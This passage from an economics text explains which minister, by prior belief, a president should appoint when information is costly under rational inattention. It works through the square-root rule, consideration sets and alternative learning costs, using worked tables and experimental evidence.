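Despite this result, the constant-posterior property would still hold if the cost of learning were proportional to the expected fall in some other measure of uncertainty, provided that merging findings lowers the cost, as it does with entropy. Changing the measure would move the two peaks in the minister's scores, but the peaks would still be the same for ministers with different priors. One of the two kinds of cost that best fit Dean and Neligh's data has this form. The other is a nonlinear function of the fall in entropy, and the property need not hold under it.

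Their third experiment tested the property directly. They told 54 people how likely each of two states was, varied that probability, and paid $10 for a correct answer. The table shows how often people were right.

| Prior for the likelier state | Right in that state | Right in the other state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 77% | 71% |
| 0.60 | 88% | 62% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 91% | 49% |

Precision rises in the likelier state and falls in the other, as it does for the ministers. People also used what they had seen sensibly. No more than 2 per cent clearly acted against their own information at the first three priors, and 11 per cent did so at 0.85. But the change in precision alone doesn't prove that they had looked for different evidence, because people with the same unclear impression of the screen would also lean towards the likelier answer.

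The constant-posterior property also gives a sharper prediction. Suppose that someone who begins at even odds is right 70 per cent of the time when she picks the first action. If the prior for that action's state then rises to 0.75, she is already surer than she would choose to become, so she should stop looking and pick that action every time. Between 27 and 35 per cent of people who should have stopped did so, depending on the prior. Among those who should have gone on looking, between 0 and 13 per cent picked the same action every time. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most of the people who should have stopped did not. Errors in estimating each person's stopping point may account for some of this.

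In theory, people who should have kept gathering evidence would stop at the same beliefs as before. Dean and Neligh made six comparisons, two at each of the higher priors, and found a significant difference in only one. This support is weaker than it seems, because the comparisons involved 28 people at a prior of 0.60, ten at 0.75 and eight at 0.85, and a real change could easily go undetected in groups as small as the last two.

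## The best agent when there are two actions

Suppose the president is now 80 per cent sure that a tax cut would help, and that λ is still 0.455, so x is 9. In 1,000 such decisions, she would expect a cut to help in 800 and do harm in 200. The table shows the mistakes she would expect from three ministers.

| Minister's prior | Good cuts missed (of 800) | Harmful cuts made (of 200) | Total mistakes |
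|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (aligned) | 12.5 | 87.5 | 100 |
| 0.667 | 35 | 42.5 | 77.5 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If she appoints the minister at two-thirds instead of the aligned one, she avoids 45 harmful cuts and loses 22.5 good ones. Appointing the minister at even odds would avoid another 22.5 harmful cuts but lose 45 more good ones, which cancels the gain. The aligned minister and the minister at even odds are each right 90 per cent of the time, while the minister at two-thirds is right 92.25 per cent of the time.

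The minister at two-thirds is the best possible candidate. His precision is 0.956 when a cut would help and 0.7875 when it would do harm, compared with 0.984 and 0.563 for the aligned minister. He also leaves taxes alone more often, in about 19 per cent of cases instead of 12.5 per cent.

### The square-root rule

To find the best minister for any president, we put the minister's two precisions into her payoff. It helps to write them in this form first:

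P(R|r) = x/(x² − 1) × (x − (1 − m)/m)

P(L|l) = x/(x² − 1) × (x − m/(1 − m))

The president gives the first a weight of p and the second a weight of 1 − p, so her payoff is

x/(x² − 1) × (x − D),

where

D = p(1 − m)/m + (1 − p)m/(1 − m).

The minister's prior affects her payoff only through D, which we can call the loss term. Its first part is large when he doubts that a cut would help, because he then misses good cuts. Its second part is large when he is confident that a cut would help, because he then makes harmful ones. The president wants the value of m that makes the sum as small as possible. Setting the derivative of D to zero gives

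p/m² = (1 − p)/(1 − m)²,

and taking square roots gives

m/(1 − m) = √(p/(1 − p)).

Both parts of D curve upwards, so this is a minimum. Solving for the prior itself gives m = √p/(√p + √(1 − p)).

Senkov proves the rule this way, but his derivative condition has a typo. The second denominator contains the principal's prior instead of the agent's. The same typo appears in *Essays on Endogenous Information Acquisition in Economics* (Ilinov 2023), the dissertation of another of the four co-authors. The next line is correct in both proofs, so the typo doesn't affect either one.

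In the example, the president's odds are 4 to 1, so the best minister's are 2 to 1. The minister leans the same way as the president, but half as much contrary evidence would bring him to even odds. One finding that was twice as likely if the cut would do harm would be enough for him, while the president would need two such findings, independent of each other.

### Which ministers beat the aligned one

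The loss term D equals 1 both for an aligned minister, where it is (1 − p) + p, and for a minister at even odds, where it is p + (1 − p). Since D has a single lowest point and curves upwards on both sides, it is below 1 for every prior between these two and above 1 for every prior outside them. So as long as the aligned minister studies at all, the ministers who do better than him are exactly those whose priors lie between one-half and p.

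The two ends tie because the president expects either minister to be right 90 per cent of the time. The aligned minister always stops when he is 90 per cent sure, and the president agrees with his estimate because she shares his prior. The minister at even odds is right 90 per cent of the time in each state, so the president expects the same accuracy whichever state she thinks is likelier.

By the constant-posterior property, every minister who studies expects to be right 90 per cent of the time. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, use a version of this property as an axiom, which they call Locally Invariant Posteriors. The president expects the minister whose prior is two-thirds to do better than that. When his study favours the cut, he is 90 per cent sure that it would help, while she would be 95 per cent sure. When it finds against the cut, he is 90 per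 cent sure that the cut would do harm, while she would be only 82 per cent sure. She expects the favourable finding about four times in five, so overall she expects him to be right 92.25 per cent of the time.

The minister at two-thirds is not much better than ministers with similar beliefs. One at 0.6 is right 91.9 per cent of the time, and one at 0.75 is right 91.5 per cent of the time. The president loses more by choosing a minister who is more confident than she is. A minister at 0.85, only slightly more confident than the president, is right 86.9 per cent of the time.

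### Why a small difference pays

For entropy costs, the algebra confirms the finding of Ilinov and colleagues that a small misalignment always benefits the principal. A more general reason comes from how the aligned minister decides when to stop learning.

Someone with the president's prior would choose a study at which any slight change in the design alters accuracy and cost by almost the same amount, since otherwise he could do better by making the change. A minister who is slightly less sure chooses a slightly different study, which is more informative. That study would have a higher cost for someone with the president's prior, so its accuracy, judged by the same prior, must be higher by nearly as much. The president gets the extra accuracy without bearing the extra cost.

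A minister with a prior of 0.79, for instance, is more accurate than the aligned minister by 0.0039. For the aligned minister, whose prior is 0.8, the same study would cost 0.0040 more than his own. He doesn't choose it because he would lose slightly overall, but for the president the extra accuracy is almost entirely a gain.

The new minister's different opinion also does some harm, since he designs the study for odds that she thinks are wrong. When the difference is very small, doubling it roughly doubles the gain from extra information but quadruples this harm. The gain is therefore larger than the harm at first, but the harm catches up as the difference grows.

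The argument needs two conditions. First, the president must lean one way. If she is at even odds, an aligned minister is already as uncertain as possible, and moving his belief in either direction reduces what he learns. Second, the aligned minister must be studying the question. If the president is 95 per cent sure, an aligned minister learns nothing, and neither does a minister who is 94 per cent sure. A small difference of opinion then neither helps nor harms her, and she needs a larger one to benefit.

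The minister at two-thirds has a learning cost of 0.142 by his own reckoning, compared with 0.080 for the aligned minister. The president gains 0.0225 in accuracy by choosing him over the aligned minister. If she had to compensate him in full for the extra 0.062, she would be better off with the aligned minister.

### What the tilt costs

We can separate the two effects by comparing each minister's study with the best study that contains the same amount of information but is designed entirely for the president's odds. The third column of the next table gives the accuracy of that best study. The table measures information from the president's prior of 0.8, so the amounts differ from those the ministers would calculate.

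| Minister's prior | Information in his study (nats) | Accuracy of the best study with that much information | Accuracy of his study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.667 | 0.243 | 0.928 | 0.923 |
| 0.5 | 0.248 | 0.930 | 0.900 |
| 0.3 | 0.189 | 0.906 | 0.793 |

The gap between the last two columns is the amount the president loses because of the minister's tilt. With the minister at two-thirds, she loses about 0.006, which is small compared with the 0.028 that his extra information could have gained her. The minister at even odds gathers hardly any more information useful to her than the minister at two-thirds does, but she loses 0.030 because of his tilt, which cancels the whole benefit.

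In these two cases, only the design of the study is tilted. If the president read either minister's findings, she would take the same action as he does. But she would complain that he had put too much effort into ruling out harmful cuts and too little into making sure he didn't miss good ones.

### Ministers who study but are not worth appointing

The minister at 0.3 in the last row leans the other way. He gathers slightly more information than the aligned minister, even when we measure it from the president's prior, but he is right only 79 per cent of the time, while the president could be right 80 per cent of the time by cutting taxes without any study.

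He gives up on the tax cut too easily. He starts out 30 per cent sure that a cut would help, and weak evidence is enough to lower that to 10 per cent, at which point he leaves taxes alone. The president starts at 80 per cent, so the same finding would still leave her 51 per cent sure. She would therefore do better to ignore this finding, which is the only one that makes him depart from her original plan.

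The same test works for any minister who studies. After an unfavourable finding his odds are 1/x, and the president's odds exceed his by the same factor as at the start. If her odds would still favour the cut, which happens when his prior odds are below p/(1 − p) divided by x, his study is worse than useless to her. When the president's prior is 0.8, the limit is odds of 4/9, or a prior of about 0.31. Ministers with priors between 0.1 and 0.31 all study, and she should appoint none of them. Senkov finds a similar group when the president's prior is 0.7.

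So she can't choose a minister by how much he will learn. The minister at 0.3 would learn far more than one at 0.95, who would learn nothing, but she should prefer the one at 0.95 because he would at least cut taxes.

### How different the best minister should be

The rule gives a different gap between the two priors for each president. The table keeps x at 9.

| President's prior | Best minister's prior | Difference | Accuracy, aligned minister | Accuracy, best minister |
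|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.6 | 0.551 | 0.049 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| 0.7 | 0.604 | 0.096 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.133 | 0.900 | 0.923 |
| 0.893 | 0.743 | 0.150 | 0.900 | 0.943 |
| 0.95 | 0.813 | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.963 |
| 0.98 | 0.875 | 0.105 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.081 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

A president with no opinion does best with a minister who has none either. As she becomes surer, the best minister is less sure than she is, and the gap between their priors grows until it reaches 15 percentage points, when her prior is about 0.893. Senkov finds this prior by differentiating the gap, and its exact value is 1/2 + 1/2 × √((√5 − 1)/2). Above it, the gap shrinks, because the best minister's prior approaches certainty as hers does.

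This peak partly reflects the choice of scale. Measured in odds, the two beliefs never converge again. A president at 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1 and her best minister has odds of about 10 to 1, a larger ratio than in any earlier row of the table. But near certainty, even a large change in the odds is a small change in the probability.

The largest difference of opinion is not always the most valuable one, either. While the aligned minister is still studying, the gain from replacing him with the best minister is

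x/(x² − 1) × (1 − 2√(p(1 − p))),

which rises as the president becomes surer. Once he stops studying, the gain falls, because his accuracy is then simply p and rises with her confidence. The gain is therefore greatest where her odds equal x. With x at 9, this is a prior of 0.9, where the best minister adds 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, and it happens to be close to the point of greatest difference. If information cost twice as much, x would be 3 and the gain would peak at a prior of 0.75. A president at 0.893 would still want a minister 15 points less sure than herself, but he would add less than 0.02 of a percentage point.

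### When the aligned minister would not study

An aligned minister studies only if the president's odds are below x. The best minister's odds are the square root of the president's, so he studies as long as her odds are below x². If x is 9, these limits correspond to priors of 0.9 and about 0.988. A president whose prior is between them gets some investigation only by choosing a less certain minister.

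If the president assigns a probability of 0.95 to a tax cut being good, an aligned minister would cut taxes without reading anything and be right 95 per cent of the time. The best minister would assign it a probability of 0.813. He would commission a study and be right 96.3 per cent of the time, because he would stop 52 per cent of harmful cuts and miss slightly over 1 per cent of good ones.

Here, only ministers with beliefs between about 0.68 and 0.9 do better than the aligned one, whereas before the range ran from one-half to p. A minister at even odds is still right 90 per cent of the time, but that is now clearly worse than not studying at all. This most uncertain minister can match the aligned one only when the president is unsure enough that an aligned minister would also have studied.

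These cases leave a gap in the derivation. The derivative picks the best of the ministers who study, and we still need to know whether he beats one who doesn't. Senkov closes the gap by subtracting p, the payoff from simply cutting taxes, from the payoff under the best minister who studies. After rearranging, the difference is

(x√(1 − p) − √p)²/(x² − 1).

A square is never negative, so the best minister who studies is always at least as good, and he is strictly better until the president's odds reach x².

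Above that limit, the minister chosen by the square-root rule also doesn't study. The president then does no better with him than by deciding alone, and any other minister who would cut taxes without studying is just as good. She could still find a minister who would study, but she shouldn't appoint him. If she is 99 per cent sure that a tax cut is good, a minister who is 80 per cent sure would study and be right 98 per cent of the time, but she expects to be right 99 per cent of the time without him. By her reckoning, only ten cuts in 1,000 would be harmful. He would stop more than half of those, but he would also reject more than ten good ones.

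### Why the price of information drops out

The square-root rule depends only on the president's prior. In her payoff, x appears outside the brackets and as a constant inside them, but not in the loss term. Changing λ therefore changes how accurate every minister is without changing which minister is best.

For the president at 0.8, the best minister is at two-thirds whatever the value of λ, but the choice of minister matters less when λ is lower and information is easier to acquire. If λ were twice its original value, this minister would be right 82.5 per cent of the time. An aligned minister would not study and would be right 80 per cent of the time, and a minister at even odds would be right 75 per cent of the time. If λ were half its original value, all three would be right about 99 per cent of the time, with the best minister ahead by a quarter of a percentage point.

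This is useful to a president who doesn't know how hard the subject is to study, but Senkov warns that it probably holds only with the entropy cost.

### A possible link to misjudged probabilities

Senkov also notices that the rule resembles a well-known pattern in psychology. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people facing risky choices act as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and large ones smaller. The best minister's prior differs from the president's in the same way. If she gives a state a 10 per cent chance, he gives it 25 per cent, and if she gives it 90, he gives it 75.

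Senkov suggests that evolution could have produced the pattern by acting as the principal. In this account, natural selection favours decisions that help people survive, however much mental effort they take, while people dislike the effort. Selection would then favour people who underrate their own certainty, because they would investigate more.

This explanation has at least two problems. Thinking takes time and energy, which also affect survival, so natural selection almost certainly depends on them too. And the choices Tversky and Kahneman had in mind are mostly gambles with stated odds, where there is nothing to investigate. Misjudging probabilities has no benefit there, so the explanation works only if people acquired the habit in situations where they could learn more and then carried it over to these gambles.

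## More than two actions: which options the agent considers

Suppose the president is choosing between an income tax cut, a sales tax cut and no cut, and that exactly one of the three is right. In 1,400 such decisions, she would expect the income tax cut to be right 900 times, the sales tax cut 400 times and no cut 100 times. Her prior is therefore 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14, or about 64, 29 and 7 per cent. The right action is still worth 1, the others are worth 0, and x is still 9.

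With two actions, we wrote the minister's precisions in terms of his prior and looked for the best prior. With more actions this is awkward, because some ministers ignore one of the options and the formulas depend on which one. Ilinov and colleagues avoid this by first letting the president choose how often the minister takes each action, then finding which minister would behave that way.

### Choosing frequencies first

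Let b(i) be the frequency with which the minister expects to take action i, by his own prior. Under the logit rule of Matějka and McKay, his chance of taking action i in a given state is proportional to b(i) if the action is wrong there and to x × b(i) if it is right. In state j these weights add up to 1 + δb(j), where δ (delta) is x − 1. His precision in state j is therefore

x × b(j) / (1 + δb(j)).

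The minister's prior does not appear in this formula, because the frequencies already contain everything about it that affects his precision. So the president can pretend that she sets the frequencies herself, as long as they add up to 1, and choose them to maximise the sum over all states of

p(j) × x × b(j) / (1 + δb(j)).

This works like dividing a budget. A little more frequency for action j raises her payoff at the rate p(j) × x / (1 + δb(j))², which falls as b(j) grows. She should spend first on the likeliest action, and spread to others once its return has fallen far enough. At the best division, every action in use has the same return, so 1 + δb(i) must be proportional to the square root of p(i). If K actions are in use and S is the sum of √p(j) over those actions, the solution is

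b(i) = ((K + δ) × √p(i)/S − 1) / δ.

In the example, the square roots are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 and δ is 8. With all three actions in use, the minister expects to take them with frequencies of 0.5625, 0.333 and 0.104. The president weights the states differently, so she expects the minister to take them with frequencies of 0.657, 0.286 and 0.057.

### Finding a minister who would behave that way

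With two actions, some minister will produce any frequency the president wants, because the frequency changes smoothly as the prior moves from 0 to 1. With more actions this needs a proof. Ilinov and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, a theorem that establishes that a set of linear equations has a non-negative solution by showing that a related set of inequalities has none. For state-matching payoffs, we can also write down a suitable prior directly. With N states and N actions, it is

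m(i) = (1 + δb(i)) / (N + δ).

These probabilities add up to 1. We can check that the minister would choose the intended frequencies with a test from *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2018). Each action has a weight in each state, equal to exp(payoff/λ), and we use the minister's frequencies to find the average weight in each state. For each action, we then multiply each state's prior by the action's weight there, divide by the state's average weight, and add up the results across states. The total must be exactly 1 for every action the minister uses and at most 1 for every action he doesn't.

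Here the average weight in state j is 1 + δb(j), which cancels the numerator of the formula for the prior. Each action's total is then (x + N − 1)/(N + δ), which equals 1. The test has to cover unused actions because Matějka and McKay's earlier condition checked only the actions in use. Always taking the same action satisfies that condition whatever the prior, so we can't use it to determine whether the minister should consider another action.

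For the frequencies above, the formula gives a prior of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

The president still can't get every decision rule she might want. A complete rule for three states and three actions has six free probabilities, but the frequencies have only two. As Senkov points out, if she could choose all six, she would ask for the right action every time.

### The general square-root rule

The best minister's probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the president's, so for any two states

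m(i)/m(j) = √(p(i)/p(j)).

The agent ranks the states in the same order as the principal, but for any two states he is less sure than she is which is the true one. Unless she thinks all the states equally likely, he gives her most likely state a lower probability than she does and her least likely state a higher one. His probability for a state in the middle can be higher or lower than hers. She gives the sales tax cut 29 per cent and he gives it 33, but if her prior had been 40, 39 and 21 per cent, he would have given the middle state 36 per cent, which is lower than her 39.

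The next table shows how many times each minister would be right in the president's 1,400 decisions.

| Minister | Income tax cut right (900) | Sales tax cut right (400) | No cut right (100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 866 | 304 | 0 | 83.6% |
| Best (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 828 | 327 | 51 | 86.2% |
| Equal probabilities | 736 | 327 | 82 | 81.8% |

The aligned minister never leaves taxes alone. The best minister leaves them alone about 80 times and is right to do so in 51 of those cases. He misses 38 more good income tax cuts than the aligned minister, but he makes up for this in the other two states.

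With two actions, a completely uncertain minister did as well as the aligned one whenever the aligned one studied. That is no longer true here, because the aligned minister studies but ignores the third option, and he does better than a minister who divides his attention equally among all three. The two do equally well only if the aligned minister considers every option.

### Uncertainty in the right places

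"More uncertain" is also less clear with three states, because a person can be unsure in many different ways. If a minister considers every action, his accuracy by the president's prior is

(x/δ) × (1 − L/(N + δ)),

where L is the sum of p(j)/m(j) over all the states. L equals N for the aligned minister and also for the completely uncertain one. A minister who considers everything does better than they do only if his L is below N, and the square-root rule makes L as small as possible.

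When information is easy enough to acquire that x is 20, the aligned minister considers all three options and is right 90.9 per cent of the time, while the best minister is right 93.0 per cent. Another minister gives the income tax cut a prior probability of 45 per cent, the sales tax cut 10 per cent and no cut 45 per cent. His prior has an entropy of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the president's, so he starts out more uncertain than she does. But his L is 4.4, and he is right only 84.0 per cent of the time, because he gives a lot of weight to an option she thinks unlikely to be right and too little to her second favourite. A president who looked only for an uncertain minister could easily appoint him.

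### Options the minister never takes

Economists call the actions that someone takes with positive probability the consideration set. Caplin and colleagues derived this set for a shopper who knows that exactly one of several products is good, which is the aligned minister's problem in a different setting. If we list the options from most to least likely, the shopper considers the first K, where K is the largest number for which

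m(K) > (m(1) + … + m(K)) / (K + δ).

The right side of this condition is the probability that the shopper still gives to a considered option after rejecting it in favour of another. For the aligned minister, who considers two options, it is (13/14)/10, or 9.3 per cent. He starts out giving the third option only 7.1 per cent, which is already less than the probability he would leave on an option he had studied and rejected, so studying it would not be worth the effort.

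He learns nothing about the third option either. Whichever tax he cuts, he is 83.6 per cent sure that he has chosen correctly and gives the other cut a 9.3 per cent chance of being right. His probability that neither tax should be cut stays at 7.1 per cent. The best minister's prior for this third option is 16.7 per cent, well above his cutoff of 9.1 per cent, so he investigates it. Whichever option he chooses, he is 81.8 per cent sure that it is right and gives each of the other two 9.1 per cent.

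The best minister is therefore less sure of his decisions than the aligned minister, though the president expects him to be right more often. If she chose between them by how confident they sounded when they reported back, she would mistakenly choose the aligned minister.

### Why the best minister never considers fewer options

For the best minister, the cutoff has the same form, but with the square roots of the president's probabilities:

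√p(K) > (√p(1) + … + √p(K)) / (K + δ).

We can compare the two ministers by dividing each condition by its left side. The aligned minister considers the Kth option if the ratios p(1)/p(K), p(2)/p(K), ..., p(K)/p(K) add up to less than K + δ. The best minister considers it if the square roots of those ratios add up to less than K + δ. The options are ordered from most to least likely, so no ratio is below 1, and taking square roots doesn't increase any of them. The best minister therefore considers every option that the aligned minister considers.

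The best minister's set can be larger, but need not be. In the president's problem, it depends on the cost of information.

| x | Options the aligned minister considers | Options the best minister considers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 to 2.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.25 to 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 to 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Above 12 | 3 | 3 |

The best minister starts considering each option at a higher cost of information than the aligned minister does, because the square root of a ratio reaches any given limit later than the ratio itself. The number of options he considers therefore depends on this cost, even though his prior doesn't.

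Even when the two ministers consider the same options, they divide their attention differently. At x = 3, both ignore the third option, but the aligned minister is right 69.6 per cent of the time and the best minister 72.3 per cent. Here the square-root rule describes only one of several equally good ministers. A minister with a prior of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20 would do the same as one with 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Only the odds between the first two states matter, as long as the probability of the third is too low to make him consider the third option.

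Considering more options doesn't always improve the decision by much. In an example from Caplin and colleagues, a shopper chooses among ten products, each 0.8 times as likely to be the good one as the product before it. With λ at 1, the shopper considers only the first three. The square-root rule gives an agent who considers five, but under the shopper's beliefs, accuracy rises only from 31.5 to 32.6 per cent. The fourth and fifth products are seldom the good one, and because information is so costly, the agent often fails to recognise when one of them is.

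### When payoffs are not just right or wrong

These results depend more on the agent's payoffs than on the principal's. Senkov notes that if the agent still cares only about matching the state, the principal can find a prior that produces any frequencies she wants. Her own payoffs affect only which frequencies are best. Suppose the president values a correct decision in state j at v(j), while every minister values all correct decisions equally. By the same derivation, the best minister's probabilities are then proportional to √(p(j) × v(j)). If the president thought it four times as important to be right when no cut was right, she would want a minister with a prior of 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7.

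The problem is harder when the agent's payoffs don't take the state-matching form, even if the principal shares them. An option can then leave the consideration set and later return as λ, the cost of information, falls. Caplin and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 5.5 and five risky ones, each independently worth 10 or nothing with equal probability. When λ is 30, the decision-maker takes only the safe option. At 20 all six are in use, at 2 only the risky ones are, and at 1 the safe option returns. The decision-maker first uses it to avoid studying, and later as a fallback when the risky options all turn out badly. With state-matching payoffs, lowering λ never removes an option from the set.

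A safe option also causes the problem in the counterexample by Ilinov and colleagues. They set λ to 1 and consider three states and three actions. One risky action pays ln 3 (about 1.10) only in state 1, and the other pays the same amount only in state 2. Both pay nothing otherwise. The safe action pays ln(2 + ε) in every state, where ε is small and positive, so it pays about 0.74 if ε is 0.1. The weights, exp(payoff/λ), are as follows.

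| State | First risky action | Second risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |

Caplin and colleagues show that the agent's payoff, after his learning cost, depends only on the average weight in each state. The payoff is λ times the expected logarithm of that average under his prior. A higher average weight in every state therefore makes him better off whatever his prior is.

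Suppose an agent uses both risky actions, then shifts one percentage point of frequency from each to the safe action. In state 1, the average weight loses 0.03 + 0.01 and gains 0.042, so it rises slightly. The same happens in state 2, with the roles of the two risky actions swapped. In state 3, the average weight loses 0.02 and gains 0.042. The shift makes him better off in every state, so no prior can lead him to use both risky actions.

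The principal may still want the agent to study. Suppose she assigns a probability of 49 per cent to each of the first two states and 2 per cent to the third. If she could set how often he takes each action, she would have him use each risky action half the time and never use the safe one. He would then choose correctly three-quarters of the time in each of the first two states, which is worth 0.81 to her, compared with 0.74 from the safe action. But for an agent who shares her prior, the necessary study costs 0.13 and leaves 0.68, so he takes the safe action without studying.

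Choosing an agent with a different prior hardly helps the principal. An agent who leans towards state 1 will study whether to take the first risky action or the safe one. The best such agent is about 59 per cent sure of state 1 and is worth 0.75 to her. An agent who leans equally far towards state 2 is worth the same. She wants the agent to tell the first two states apart and act on the answer in both, but neither agent will do this.

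The original proof is less direct. It uses Farkas' lemma to show that no prior leads an agent to use all three actions. In both the 2022 paper and Senkov's dissertation, the proof swaps states and actions in its inequalities and gives the wrong bound on ε, but the conclusion holds once these errors are corrected. Ilinov and colleagues also remark that the principal's best rule mixes only two actions, so showing that no agent uses all three would not be enough to show that she loses anything. She loses here because no agent will use both of the risky actions she wants, although extra payments for taking particular actions could get him to do so.

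## How the result depends on the flexibility and cost of learning

So far the minister could order any study he liked, and he alone bore its entropy cost. To see how much the result depends on these assumptions, we return to the choice between a tax cut and no cut. We first limit what the minister can learn, then change the cost of learning, and finally let the president bear some of it.

### Learning everything or nothing

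Suppose the minister can find out for certain whether a tax cut would help, at a cost of 0.2, and has no other way to learn. If his prior that it would help is 0.85, he would be right 85 per cent of the time without studying. Certainty would add only 0.15, which is less than the cost, so he cuts taxes at once. If his prior is 0.5, certainty would add 0.5, so he studies the question and is always right.

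In general, certainty is worth 1 − m to a minister who leans towards the cut and m to one who leans against it, so it is worth most at even odds. With a cost of 0.2, every minister whose prior is between 0.2 and 0.8 learns the truth. Ilinov and colleagues open their 2022 paper with an example of this kind and conclude that appointing the most uncertain minister is always optimal for the president, because that minister is willing to learn if any minister is.

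The president has many equally good choices, though. If her prior is 0.85, she does just as well with a minister at 0.75 or 0.25 as with one at 0.5. The minister at 0.25 leans the other way and would be a bad appointment if he could design his own study, but here his prior stops mattering once he knows the answer. A president at 0.7 has no reason to appoint a minister with a different prior, since one who shares hers already learns the truth.

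### One level of precision for both states

Senkov also considers a minister who can choose how accurate his study is, but must accept the same accuracy in both states. The study is right with probability f whether a cut would help or do harm.

As an example, let the cost be 2 × (f − 1/2)². A useless study, with f at 1/2, then costs nothing, and a perfect one costs 0.5. A minister who means to act on the findings expects a payoff of

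m × f + (1 − m) × f − 2 × (f − 1/2)² = f − 2 × (f − 1/2)².

This payoff does not depend on the minister's prior, so every minister who studies chooses the same study. The payoff is highest when 4 × (f − 1/2) = 1, which gives f = 0.75. This study costs 0.125 and leaves the minister with 0.625. A minister who is already more than 62.5 per cent sure, in either direction, does better by acting at once, so only those with priors between 0.375 and 0.625 study.

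| President's prior | Accuracy, aligned minister | Accuracy, minister at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The president whose prior is 0.7 strictly gains from a more uncertain minister, because an aligned minister would not study. Any president whose prior is between 0.625 and 0.75 also strictly gains. The president whose prior is 0.8 does not, because after an unfavourable finding she would still be 57 per cent sure that a cut would help and would not want a minister to drop it.

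Senkov proves that with any cost of this kind, the president can always choose optimally by picking a minister who is less certain than she is. He calls the result quite weak, and it is, because she is indifferent among all ministers who study and among all who cut taxes without studying. If her belief is 0.6, for example, she has no reason to prefer a minister at 0.5 to one who agrees with her.

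Few real investigations are this rigid. A minister who commissions a survey can pay for a larger sample, which reduces both kinds of error, but he can also decide how large a majority would persuade him, which allows his prior to influence the investigation again.

### Effort that may come to nothing

Szalay (2005), and later Ball and Gao, used another simple learning technology in their work on banning safe actions. The agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, learns the state with probability e, and otherwise learns nothing.

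Let the cost of effort be e²/2. If the minister learns nothing, he acts on his first opinion, so effort is worth more to him the less he trusts that opinion. If he leans towards the cut, his best effort is 1 − m. A minister with m = 0.7 learns the state with probability 0.3, and one with m = 0.5 learns it with probability 0.5.

For a president at 0.7, the aligned minister is right 79 per cent of the time, because he learns the truth in 30 per cent of cases and is right in 70 per cent of the rest. The minister at even odds is right 85 per cent of the time if he cuts taxes when he has learned nothing. Senkov concludes that the president strictly prefers the most uncertain minister, since the minister's different opinion has no disadvantage.

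However, it matters what the minister does when he learns nothing. A minister with a belief of 0.49 works almost as hard, but he leaves taxes alone when his effort fails and is right only about 64 per cent of the time. A cautious president would choose someone with a belief of 0.51.

In all these cases a less certain minister is at least as willing to learn, and he doesn't design his study around odds that the president thinks are wrong. She therefore still benefits from his uncertainty, and can choose a minister who believes the odds are even, or just short of even, without doing worse than with any other minister who learns. Only flexible learning gives her a reason to choose someone well short of even odds, because the minister's study then becomes more tilted as he becomes less certain.

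### Why the entropy cost is open to criticism

Now suppose the minister again designs his own study. An entropy cost depends on the learner's prior, and the effect can be large. For example, if λ is 0.5, a test that is right 90 per cent of the time in either state costs 0.184 for a minister whose prior is 0.5, 0.073 for one whose prior is 0.9 and 0.009 for one whose prior is 0.99. The cost is so low at 0.99 because he expects to learn almost nothing from the test.

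Ilinov et al. and Senkov both credit this criticism to Mensch's *Cardinal Representations of Information* (2018). Mensch proves that a ranking of information sources can be represented either as a cost or, for a given prior, as a measure of uncertainty. The restriction to a given prior matters here because the president is comparing people with different priors.

The criticism is strongest when the cost is a market price or a physical cost of producing information. A survey of the field, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), treats such costs as the same for everyone, whatever they believe. Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022), in *Experimental Cost of Information*, show that a cost based on how beliefs change is in many cases inconsistent with a model in which people pay for experiments. According to *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021), this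 inconsistency affects a whole family of entropy-related costs, because they all fall to zero as the prior approaches certainty. A simple fix, described in the same paper, is to set everyone's cost to what it would be for a person whose prior is even odds.

In defense of the entropy cost, Ilinov and colleagues point out that it arises in information theory from the problem of encoding messages efficiently, and in statistics from a model in which people gather evidence gradually and decide when to stop. It also yields the logit rule.

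The main delegation result does not seem to come from the cost's dependence on the prior. With an entropy cost, a test like this one is most costly for a minister at even odds. He still studies more than a confident minister because he has more to gain. A cost that did not depend on the prior would remove his disadvantage.

### Channel capacity

Woodford (2012), in *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice*, proposed one such cost. It measures the most information that a signal could convey to anyone, whatever that person's prior:

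channel capacity = the largest expected fall in entropy over all possible priors.

The cost is λ times this amount. For the test that is right 90 per cent of the time, the fall is largest at even odds, so the cost is 0.184 for every minister, including the one who is already 99 per cent sure.

Woodford made the change because of a vision experiment that Shaw and Shaw published in 1977. An E, T or V flashed at one of eight places around a circle, and subjects had to name the letter. They knew in advance how often a letter would appear at each place. When some places became more likely than others, three of the four subjects got better at naming letters there and worse at naming them in the rarest places.

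An entropy cost can't explain this. It weights the precision at each place by how often a letter appears there, so for a rare place, the cost of being able to read letters falls in exact proportion to how often that ability is useful. People should then be equally accurate everywhere. With a cost based on channel capacity, the ability to read letters in a rare place has a high cost even if people hardly ever use it, so they let it decline.

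The experiment had only four subjects, and its letter task differs from the minister's problem. A letter's position gives no clue to which letter it is, whereas the minister's prior gives him a reason to favour one action, so he neglects the less likely state even under an entropy cost. Channel capacity gives him an additional reason to neglect it, because he bears the full cost of precision even where he doesn't expect to need it.

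### The log-likelihood ratio cost

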